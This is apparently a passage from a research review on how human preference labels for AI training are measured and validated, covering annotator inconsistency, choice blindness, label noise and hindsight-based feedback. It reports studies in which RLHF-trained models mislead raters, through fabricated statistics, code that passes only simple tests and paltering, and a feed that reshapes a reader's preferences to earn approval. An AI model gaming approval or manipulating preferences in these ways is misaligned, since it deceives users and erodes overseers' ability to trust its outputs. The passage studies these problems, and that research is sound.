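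Sometimes, though, a person can know all the relevant facts and still be unable to rank two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who could stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. If an interviewer insists on an answer, the person will probably give one. That answer will look like a considered endorsement, but it may be closer to a non-attitude.

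A later answer does not always reflect more thought. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had people choose repeatedly which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some of the people whose choices shifted had come to consider fewer facts about the patients.

Participants' views may also depend on who picks the facts they are given. Researchers could measure this effect by having a supporter of an option brief half the participants and a critic brief the other half. If both groups end up with similar views, and still hold them a month later, those views are a fairly good criterion. If each group sides with whoever briefed it, its views mostly reflect persuasion.

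### Agreement with one's own principles

People can also check their choices against rules they already accept. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied this in an experiment with real money. They first asked participants whether they wanted certain rules to choose lotteries for them, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get A over C. Participants accepted such rules about 85% of the time, but accepted reversed versions, included to catch anyone who agrees to everything, only about 10% of the time.

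The participants then chose between lotteries themselves and often broke the rules. Those who had wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed people each rule next to the choices that conflicted with it, and let them change the rule, the choices, both or neither. In 47% of these conflicts people changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they gave up the rule, and in just over a third they left the conflict as it was.

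This method is appealing because the person both supplies the standard and decides what went wrong. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball use a similar procedure to measure attitudes to risk in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), because they think people's first, "untutored" choices may contain mistakes.

But the result depends heavily on the procedure. Herweg and colleagues removed the reversed rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better by comparison. They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they might regret, and they let everyone revise their answers, including people who had not accepted the rules. Initial support then ranged from about 40% to above 80%, depending on the rule. About 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and ultimately did not endorse the rule, and about 30% were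 mistakes.

A principle can also be wrong. Suppose someone wants an assistant always to tell the whole truth but, while waiting for a biopsy result, prefers an answer that leaves out the survival statistics. The principle implies that this choice is a mistake, but the person may decide that the principle was too simple. *On choice inconsistency*, an article on behavioural economics, argues that an outside planner can't tell which of two inconsistent choices is the mistake, and that the person may think neither is. Consistency doesn't prevent false beliefs either, as in the case of the Claude users who came to believe conspiracy theories.

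For preference labels, developers could ask annotators to accept or reject rules such as "I prefer a correct answer to a flattering one" and later show them any of their labels that broke a rule they had accepted. Developers could then measure how often annotators change the label, drop the rule or leave both alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online version of their experiment, which showed that researchers can add such a check to the end of an existing study.

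### A later self with a tolerance for regret

Kanwal and Tran turn later judgement into a formal limit on what an AI system may do, which they call reflective endorsement. They describe a person's dealings with the system as a trajectory, τ. It records, step by step, the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, what the AI did and how it presented its options. The symbol θ_T stands for the person's preferences at time T, when the evaluation takes place. A function D measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole trajectory, judged by those later preferences. It is high if they would rather have had some alternative that was readily available. The system meets the requirement if

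D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of regret that the designers are willing to tolerate.

For the advice about the start-up, T might be two years after the conversation. D might be the person's answer when a researcher asks them to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they wish the assistant had advised them to stay. If ε is 3, the advice passes despite mild regret but fails if the answer is 7. If ε were zero, the slightest regret would make it fail.

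The definition makes the choices behind a criterion explicit, but designers still have to make them. The result depends on T, since the student might judge the hints-only tutor a failure the night before the exam and a success a month later. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to measure D and which parts of the trajectory count as open to revision. They acknowledge that these decisions involve value judgements. Because D applies to what actually happened, if a person sensibly chose Lottery 1 and won nothing, that outcome could still count as evidence against the system that recommended the lottery.

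### When the AI has changed the judge

A deeper problem is that the AI may have helped form the preferences a person later uses to judge it. Suppose a reader would rate a feed of balanced news 6 out of 10 and a feed of outrage 3. After a year of outrage, the same reader would rate outrage 9 and balanced news 2. A system that tries to maximise the later rating would choose the outrage feed, because it gets a 9 by changing the reader's preferences and a 6 by showing balanced news and leaving them unchanged. The reader's later approval would be sincere, but it would not be evidence that the change was good.

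*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models such cases by letting the function that scores outcomes change along with the person. It shows that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (Fekete, 2026) discusses the same problem for technology that alters the brain. Giving the earlier self an absolute veto prevents people from making changes they deliberately seek, but if the later self has the last word, almost any intervention will look like a success. For example, someone who asks for relief from anxiety might stop valuing the caution that came with the anxiety, and be perfectly content.

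A very cautious rule would allow only policies that every version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing. But doing nothing always satisfies that rule, and Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations. They propose limiting the AI's influence instead. Designers would estimate how the person's preferences would have developed under some baseline, then cap both the total departure from that path and the change at each step. The baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. Choosing a baseline also requires a judgement about what is normal, and Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

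A validation study could use a control group as its baseline. Researchers could randomly assign some people to use an assistant for several months and others to go without it, then ask both groups to judge the same advice. If only the users approve of the advice, the assistant may have persuaded them or taught them something, and the researchers would need to find out which. This problem arises because the assistant can change people's endorsement, which is the record itself. Vote validation doesn't have this problem, because the turnout record stays correct even for people who voted because they were interviewed.

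### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers shouldn't try to match preferences at all. A preference ranks two options without giving the reasons. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty or health, and a system that learns only the ranking has no basis for extending it to new cases in a way they would endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For instance, when someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps them make an informed one rather than pretending to know which option is best.

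On this view, annotators are usually judging whether an answer meets a standard, such as being truthful or following the instructions, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Their labels are evidence about that standard. The standard is then the criterion, and it doesn't matter whether the annotator comes to like the answer. Someone who hates a blunt reply can still correctly label it as the more truthful one.

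Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds that the right check on annotators depends on why developers consult them. OpenAI wanted the labels for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to match its own researchers' judgement, and it tended to reject annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. That test is sensible when annotators stand in for the developers. If annotators are supposed to supply facts, developers should check the facts. But if a representative group of annotators has some authority to decide how the system behaves, it makes little sense to test them against the developers' answers, or even against one another, because their disagreements may be genuine.

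The best reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that somebody has to write the standard and decide when it overrides what a person wants. If planners can't tell which of someone's choices are mistakes, a developer with a few chat logs is unlikely to do better. Fekete warns that an authority that sets an official ideal of acceptable experience is deciding what sorts of minds people may have. It is less paternalistic to ask people whether they stand by an answer once they know more, because this lets them overrule both the developer's standard and their own first reaction.

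The two sides are closer than they seem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to agree on the standards, and they accept that human judgements are the final test of even formal theories of moral reasoning. Much of the remaining dispute is about which question to ask people. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. They might answer differently if asked whether developers should offer one, because they would then consider the law and the writers as well as their own enjoyment.

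People's own judgement is still not always enough. Someone who has adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment may sincerely endorse what harms them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference an AI has induced differs from serving a commitment that the person holds on reflection and remains free to revise. But Fekete holds that no weighing of earlier and later selves justifies continuing an intervention that the person refuses. An informed refusal should therefore count for more than approval that the AI may have helped to produce.

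## Asking annotators twice and swapping their answers

Whatever criterion developers choose, a label can't predict it well if the annotator would give a different answer tomorrow. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when interviewers asked people the same policy questions months apart, many people's first and second answers were almost uncorrelated. He coined the term non-attitudes for such answers, which people may give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

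Other people have relevant views but only work out an answer when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995 as the construction of preference. It could explain why people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each separately. The political scientist John Zaller suggested that people hold many considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. An annotator who thinks about tact on Monday and accuracy on Thursday could then sincerely prefer a different answer each time.

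Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in AI feedback. They recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, because they carry no information. For constructed preferences, they recommend asking the question more carefully.

### Similar prompts, different scores

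They used two existing datasets. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people and collected 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers converted each rating to a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100.

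Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to ask people the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. Their software turned each prompt into a list of numbers and measured how similar two lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

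The cutoff explains part of this. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's paired scores. But if those differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, however careful the annotators are. When the researchers used a stricter cutoff of two of each annotator's own standard deviations, 14.7% of a larger set of PluriHarms pairs still exceeded it, compared with about 5% under a bell curve. Some people probably do rate similar prompts very differently, although the larger set included less similar prompts, which people may have had good reason to rate differently.

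An annotator's score can also change without their preference changing. Someone who gives an answer 80 points one day and 60 the next may still prefer it to the other answer both times, and training a reward model on comparisons requires only a record of which answer they preferred.

Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 70 aren't repeats, because the prompts matched but the answers were different, and giving different answers different scores is just having a preference. Only 65 pairs had the same prompt and the same answer, and in 44 of those the answer also came from the same model.

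Even these 44 may not show anyone changing their mind over time. In PRISM, up to four models answer a person's opening message. The model the person rates highest continues the conversation and offers two versions of each later reply, side by side. For a short reply, the two versions could easily be identical. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation, including a reply to a thank-you that one annotator scored both 100 and 50. That annotator may have been trying to choose between two copies of the same text.

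The PluriHarms figure has a different problem because it counts some expected differences in scores as inconsistencies. The 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected four of the pairs to get different scores. For example, they thought a request for pupils' personal details should score higher than a question about how a school records grades. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", the annotator's scores differed in the direction the researchers expected.

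The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged that the two prompts asked for the same thing in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The share of scores differing by more than 30 points was 24.2% for the reactor pair, 22.2% for two questions about reverse-engineering software, and 5.0% for two harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied.

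A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the annotators may have disagreed. The first reactor prompt scored 15 points higher on average, so many annotators may have thought it was worse. The two software questions had almost the same average, 48.2 and 49.3, even though more than a fifth of annotators gave the two answers more than 30 points apart. These differences cancelled out, so a developer who compared only the averages would have missed them.

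### Two rates for the same dataset

In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report a much higher figure for PRISM, where the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. A pooled rate can differ this much from a median when a few annotators supply most of the pairs. For example, if one person has 4 inconsistent pairs out of 80 and two others each have 6 out of 10, the pooled rate is 16% (16 out of 100), but the median person's rate is 60%.

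But that can't be the explanation here. Only 103 of the roughly 388 annotators behind the 683 pairs had any inconsistent pair, so their median rate was zero. The 56.4% seems to come from a wider search that found 43,933 pairs in PRISM, 54.9% of which were classed as inconsistent. Both figures can be correct because they describe different sets of pairs.

The wider set probably consists mostly of pairs of different answers to the same prompt. Four answers to an opening message form six pairs, so about 8,000 conversations could supply up to 48,000 pairs. If so, the 56.4% mainly shows how often people clearly liked one model's answer more than another's, not whether their preferences are stable.

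### Sorting the inconsistent answers

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 closest matches in PRISM into four types:

| Type | What the score reflects | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Whatever came to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
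| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

Non-attitudes make up 57% of these 44 cases, but their share of all preference labels could be different. The researchers selected the cases because the scores disagreed, and they acknowledge that such a sample can't show how common non-attitudes are. The greeting may count as three of the cases, since three scores form three pairs.

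The sorting also depended on which preferences the researchers could imagine. They classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. Their finding that non-attitudes are concentrated in small talk therefore follows almost directly from their method. They may well be right about the greeting, but the annotator could also have been scoring it against the other answers on the screen. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, where unstable answers would matter most.

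### Harm verdicts with and without inconsistent annotators

Unstable answers matter more if they change what a model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this in PluriHarms with a different measure, which they call the inconsistency ratio. They grouped the prompts by theme and calculated, for each annotator:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's scores

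A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. A low ratio is supposed to indicate a stable view of the theme. But PluriHarms contains prompts of varying severity by design, so an annotator who separates mild requests from dangerous ones could get a higher ratio than one who reacts only to the topic.

Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, and the ratio correlated at −0.65 with annotators' mean scores. A possible explanation is that people who rate everything near 100 look consistent because their scores have little room to vary. The ratio partly corrects for this, because someone who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 has low variance both within themes and across random prompts, so their ratio can still be close to 1.

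The ceiling can still matter when someone reaches it in only some themes. Suppose two annotators each score two prompts about weapons and two about office gossip. The first gives both weapons prompts 100 and both gossip prompts 0. The second gives 80 to a question about building a weapon, 20 to one about the history of weapons, and 0 to both gossip prompts. The first annotator's ratio is 0 for both themes. The second's is about 1.26 for weapons and 0 for gossip, an average of 0.63. The first looks more consistent and rates the prompts as more harmful, but may just have read them less closely. A similar effect at the bottom of the scale would make very lenient annotators look consistent, so the ceiling doesn't necessarily explain the whole correlation. Asking the same annotators to score the same prompts again would be a better test.

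The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To get verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators at random and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to the appendix, keeping only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. These total 28, or 18.7%, so the reported figure may be the sum of the results from two opposite filters.

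Some of these reversals would probably happen with any half of the annotators. Li and colleagues chose prompts on which people were likely to disagree, aiming to take 84% from the middle of their harm scale. A small change in who votes can reverse a close verdict. Comparing the results with random halves of the group would show how many reversals are due to inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict the ratio from an annotator's age, education, politics, personality and other traits. These traits explained almost none of the variation. The theme of the prompts accounted for about half of the variance in their model, and differences between annotators for only about a tenth. People who falsely claim to have voted, by contrast, tend to be educated and interested in politics. If the result holds for better measures of stability, developers who want to screen annotators will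 have to use their answers rather than their traits.

### Studies that asked the same question again

Keswani and colleagues tested this much more directly, because they planned the repeats. In every session, participants saw six choices between two kidney patients twice, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions and passed the attention checks. They departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice.

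Someone who tossed a coin would depart from their own most common answer about 38% of the time over ten repeats, so even on the hardest choices people weren't simply guessing. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and less stable when the facts were more evenly split. People who took longer to answer were also less stable, which could mean they found the choice hard. Models trained on the choices of the least stable participants had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than models trained on those of the most stable.

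*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test with AI answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

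These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason than most annotators to hold a view, yet they often failed to repeat it. This didn't always mean they reversed their choice, because they could also say the second time that the answers were about the same. With only ten people, the difference in consistency between strong and slight preferences could be chance, but it fits the finding that close calls are less stable. The researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

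Other judgements of AI text are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were, then rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Individual annotators gave highly stable ratings but did not agree much with one another. Agreement between annotators was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each annotator may have had a steady idea of "similar meaning" that the others did not share.

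### Swapping the chosen answer

A person who can't repeat a choice may not have held it firmly. Psychologists have tested this by secretly replacing what someone chose and then asking why they chose it. In a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on 50 people recruited online. Each of them compared 20 pairs of AI answers and had to explain half of their choices. The explanation page showed only the answer they had supposedly picked, but for four of the 20 choices it showed the one they had rejected.

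Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is linked to the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The swap happened after people had chosen, so it mainly tested whether they remembered the text and were willing to object. It doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary. Someone can sensibly choose the better of two hotels and later fail to notice that the confirmation page describes the other one. Many participants did seem to remember something, since in 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%) their explanation matched the answer they had originally picked, although they didn't say that the page was wrong. The explanation clearly matched the swapped answer in only 42 cases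 (21%), and in another 71 (35.5%) it was too vague to match either.

Some people may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since they were being paid to finish a task and had little reason to object. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. To test whether the original choices were stable, Wu would have had to show people both answers again and let them choose a second time.

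The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on annotators' explanations, which a developer might ask for to make sure that people think before they choose. Wu's participants sometimes gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, and these explanations were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write.

Earlier experiments also found that a swap can affect what people want later. People who wrongly believed they had chosen a face tended to favour it in later choices, and false feedback about political attitudes shifted how people intended to vote. These results support the idea that people construct some preferences on the spot, using what they believe they chose before, but they don't show that every undetected swap reveals such a preference.

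Wu also tested 15 language models as replacement judges by telling each one, falsely, that it had preferred the other answer. Nine almost never accepted the false claim when their earlier reasoning was in the conversation. Without that reasoning, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. These were older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and current ones may behave differently.

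### What wrong labels do to a reward model

The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed isn't an error rate for preference labels, because developers don't secretly swap their annotators' answers. Labels can still be wrong for other reasons, and Wu ran a separate experiment to see how much damage wrong labels do. Wu took 160,800 pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected for early work on Claude, reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained reward models on the result.

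In a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved when 32.6% were wrong. But the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who monitored only accuracy might not notice that the gap had shrunk.

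The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this difference. If a share s of labels is reversed at random, and a share p of the original labels favoured A, the new share favouring A is

p′ = s + (1 − 2s) × p

If answer A is one point ahead of B, annotators pick A 73% of the time. Reversing 20% of the labels lowers this to 64%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.57 points. The gap shrinks by almost half, but with enough data, A stays ahead until half of the labels are reversed. So random errors can halve the gap without halving the reward model's ability to pick the better answer.

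With limited data, the model does start to get the order wrong. After Wu reversed 10% of the labels, the small model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently. Its accuracy barely changed because it corrected almost as many pairs as it newly got wrong. It also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as the share of reversed labels rose from zero to 30%.

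Errors concentrated on close calls were much more harmful. Wu reversed the labels for the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and this nearly destroyed the signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People are least stable on close calls, which makes this result seem worrying, but the experiment is a better model of a systematic bias, such as always choosing the more flattering of two similar answers, than of non-attitudes. Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas an annotator with no preference would guess and pick each answer about half the time.

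Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the results with the model trained on the original labels. When half of the labels were reversed, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones. But the corrupted model's own scores for its chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew. A reward model can therefore appear to improve a system without doing so. The scoring model was itself trained on ordinary human labels, so the test can't show whether people would have endorsed the answers that scored better.

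### How far consistency goes

Repeat tests do set a limit on how well a label can predict endorsement. Suppose an annotator has a usual preference in each comparison but departs from it with probability e, independently each time. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

1 − 2e × (1 − e)

If annotators agree with themselves 68% of the time, as the ChatGPT users did, e is 0.2. Even if they would always endorse their usual preference on reflection, a single label would match what they endorse only 80% of the time. If they would endorse their usual preference in 80% of comparisons, that match would fall to 68%.

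The same 68% could also arise if an annotator had a firm view on 36% of comparisons and guessed on the rest. A single label would then match their endorsement at most 68% of the time. Two answers to each question aren't enough to distinguish this annotator from one who occasionally slips. More answers are, because someone who is guessing will keep switching, while someone who occasionally slips will mostly give the same answer. Keswani and colleagues asked about each repeated choice up to ten times, which is enough to start to tell them apart.

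Averaging several answers from the same person reduces the effect of slips, but it can also hide a real change of mind. A participant in the kidney study might decide after a few sessions that a patient's drinking shouldn't count against them. A developer who treated the conflict between earlier and later answers as noise would discard the view the participant had thought about most. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone rarely reveal whether a change came from reflection, tiredness or a simpler rule. Asking people why they changed their answers could help, although Wu's results are a reason not to rely on those explanations alone.

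Perfect consistency, however, does not guarantee that annotators would endorse their choices. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat test. The shopper who wanted 8K resolution would probably have kept approving of the assistant's confident answer until the product arrived.

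## Experiments that show raters the outcome

Researchers can test whether people still approve of advice once they know how it turned out, without waiting for them to find out on their own. They ask people to rate the advice, tell them the outcome, and ask them to rate it again. Some researchers skip the second rating and compare the first with an objective score, such as whether the answer was correct. That comparison shows whether the raters were wrong by the researchers' standard, which the raters may not share.

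### Buying first and finding out later

Liang and colleagues did both. In their simulated shop, each product has a price and eight other features, and only the assistant has the full list of features. A larger language model, playing the customer, read conversations with two rival shops and picked the service it found more satisfactory. The researchers used 10,000 of these choices for training.

One assistant learned from choices that the simulated customer made right after the conversations. For the other, the customer compared the shops only after deciding what to buy and finding out whether the purchase had the required feature. Liang and colleagues call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

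With immediate feedback, satisfaction climbed during training while the customers' results got worse. In one version of the experiment, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average score for meeting the customer's goal was −0.71. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no other outcome scores below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the goal score was 0.18. The pattern was the same when the simulated customers wanted advice on restaurants or online courses.

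Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Each person got one shopping task with a fixed requirement, and could ask about the required feature, ask about the price, or go straight to a decision. Each person saw pregenerated replies from one of the two assistants. After deciding whether to buy, people rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

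| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Goal score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, a person's first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase met their goal, though it did for the other assistant. How well a first rating predicts the outcome therefore depends on which assistant people are rating.

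This is unusually direct evidence that people withdraw their approval when they learn the facts, but it comes from an easy case. The researchers assigned the requirement, so participants could not decide that a 4K screen was good enough. The whole study took about five minutes, so the second rating measures a reaction to bad news more than the long-term satisfaction that Liang and colleagues say it represents.

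People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If the assistant had wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they never found out, so the experiment couldn't record any regret about it.

### Simulating the consequences

Developers can't have thousands of people buy unsuitable televisions just to train an assistant, so RLHS uses a language model to predict what would happen. Human raters and the language model are both unreliable, but they make different kinds of mistakes.

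Suppose a television has a 10% chance of having the feature a customer needs. A suitable set is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant persuades the customer that the chance is 90%, they expect the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and they rate the conversation highly. A simulator using the true odds would put the value of the same purchase at 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, whatever the assistant said. If the rating is based on that value, the assistant can improve it only by leading the customer to a better decision, which here is buying nothing. This works only if the assistant's sales talk is kept out of the simulator's input, because otherwise it could distort the prediction too.

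Now suppose the simulator wrongly puts the chance at 70%. The purchase then looks worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is better than buying nothing, so training teaches the assistant to recommend the television. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's estimates, since nothing it tells the customer can change them. This is an advantage over immediate feedback, but training can still teach the assistant to steer customers towards products the simulator overrates. If the simulator overestimated the benefits of crash diets, for example, the assistant would learn to recommend them, perhaps without saying anything false.

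To see how much the simulator's accuracy matters, Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the much smaller model they were training. The goal score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71. The shop is an easy test, though, because the simulator only has to determine whether a product has a listed feature. For advice about joining a start-up, it would have to predict several years of someone's career.

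They also worked out how far ahead a rater needs to see. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit at each step lies between a lowest value and a highest value, then a rater who sees N steps ahead can misjudge the difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest − lowest) / (1 − γ)

With monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and a monthly benefit between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 10. The error can be as large as 9 with N = 0, about 2.5 with a year of hindsight and about 0.2 with three years. Raters need very little hindsight to judge the television because the buyer learns almost everything on the first day. The formula assumes that the consequences shown to the rater are the true ones, so it leaves out errors caused by a bad simulator.

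A rater can also see a true outcome and still lack the information needed to judge it. Liang and colleagues describe a case where a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so the customer had nothing to complain about in the feedback. The goal score for that purchase is 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer couldn't regret missing a cheaper machine they had never heard about. The researchers also tried giving the simulated customer complete information, which fixes this problem in a simulation but is rarely possible with real purchases.

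The simulated customers seem to have behaved like real ones, at least in this shop. In a separate study, 30 people judged each of 10 pairs of conversations, and the model's choice matched the majority every time. But ten pairs is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it on all ten about 6% of the time.

### Approval checked against an answer key

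Researchers don't need a simulator when they already know which answers are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's approval of a model's answers with the answers' correctness, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Readers had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, and could consult the passage. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

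The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with general preference data from the public Chatbot Arena and once with people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students also relied on a few simple tests. Training made people approve of the answers more often but barely improved correctness:

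| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns are false-positive rates. Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it missed. The raters didn't put in less effort either, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Some of those programs passed every test a student wrote but failed most of the official ones, and the trained question-answering model made up statistics that readers found convincing.

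Later work undermined the widespread view that these results prove ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and experiments and found what they call major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and made it very easy for a model to earn a high reward without doing the task. When they fixed these problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The increases in the table may therefore mostly reflect faulty training, and they are not reliable evidence of RLHF's normal effect.

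Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. Other experiments, including the simulated shop, support that broader claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also tested a shopping assistant and found that after RLHF more than 80% of its answers got the top satisfaction rating. The same training increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true).

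The error rates from before training are probably less affected by the bugs, and they are still high. Readers misjudged 41% to 43% of the question-answering model's outputs, while random guessing would misjudge 50%. Three minutes was apparently not enough to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words. Wen and colleagues did not show raters the correct answers and ask them to judge again, presumably because few people would stand by an approval based on a clear mistake. For factual questions like these, an answer key is a fair substitute for a second rating.

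### Flattering advice about a quarrel

When a user asks whether they were wrong to leave a friend off a guest list, there is no answer key to check the response against, and an assistant can please them by saying they did nothing wrong. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. Several experiments have compared how people rate sycophantic responses with how those responses affect them.

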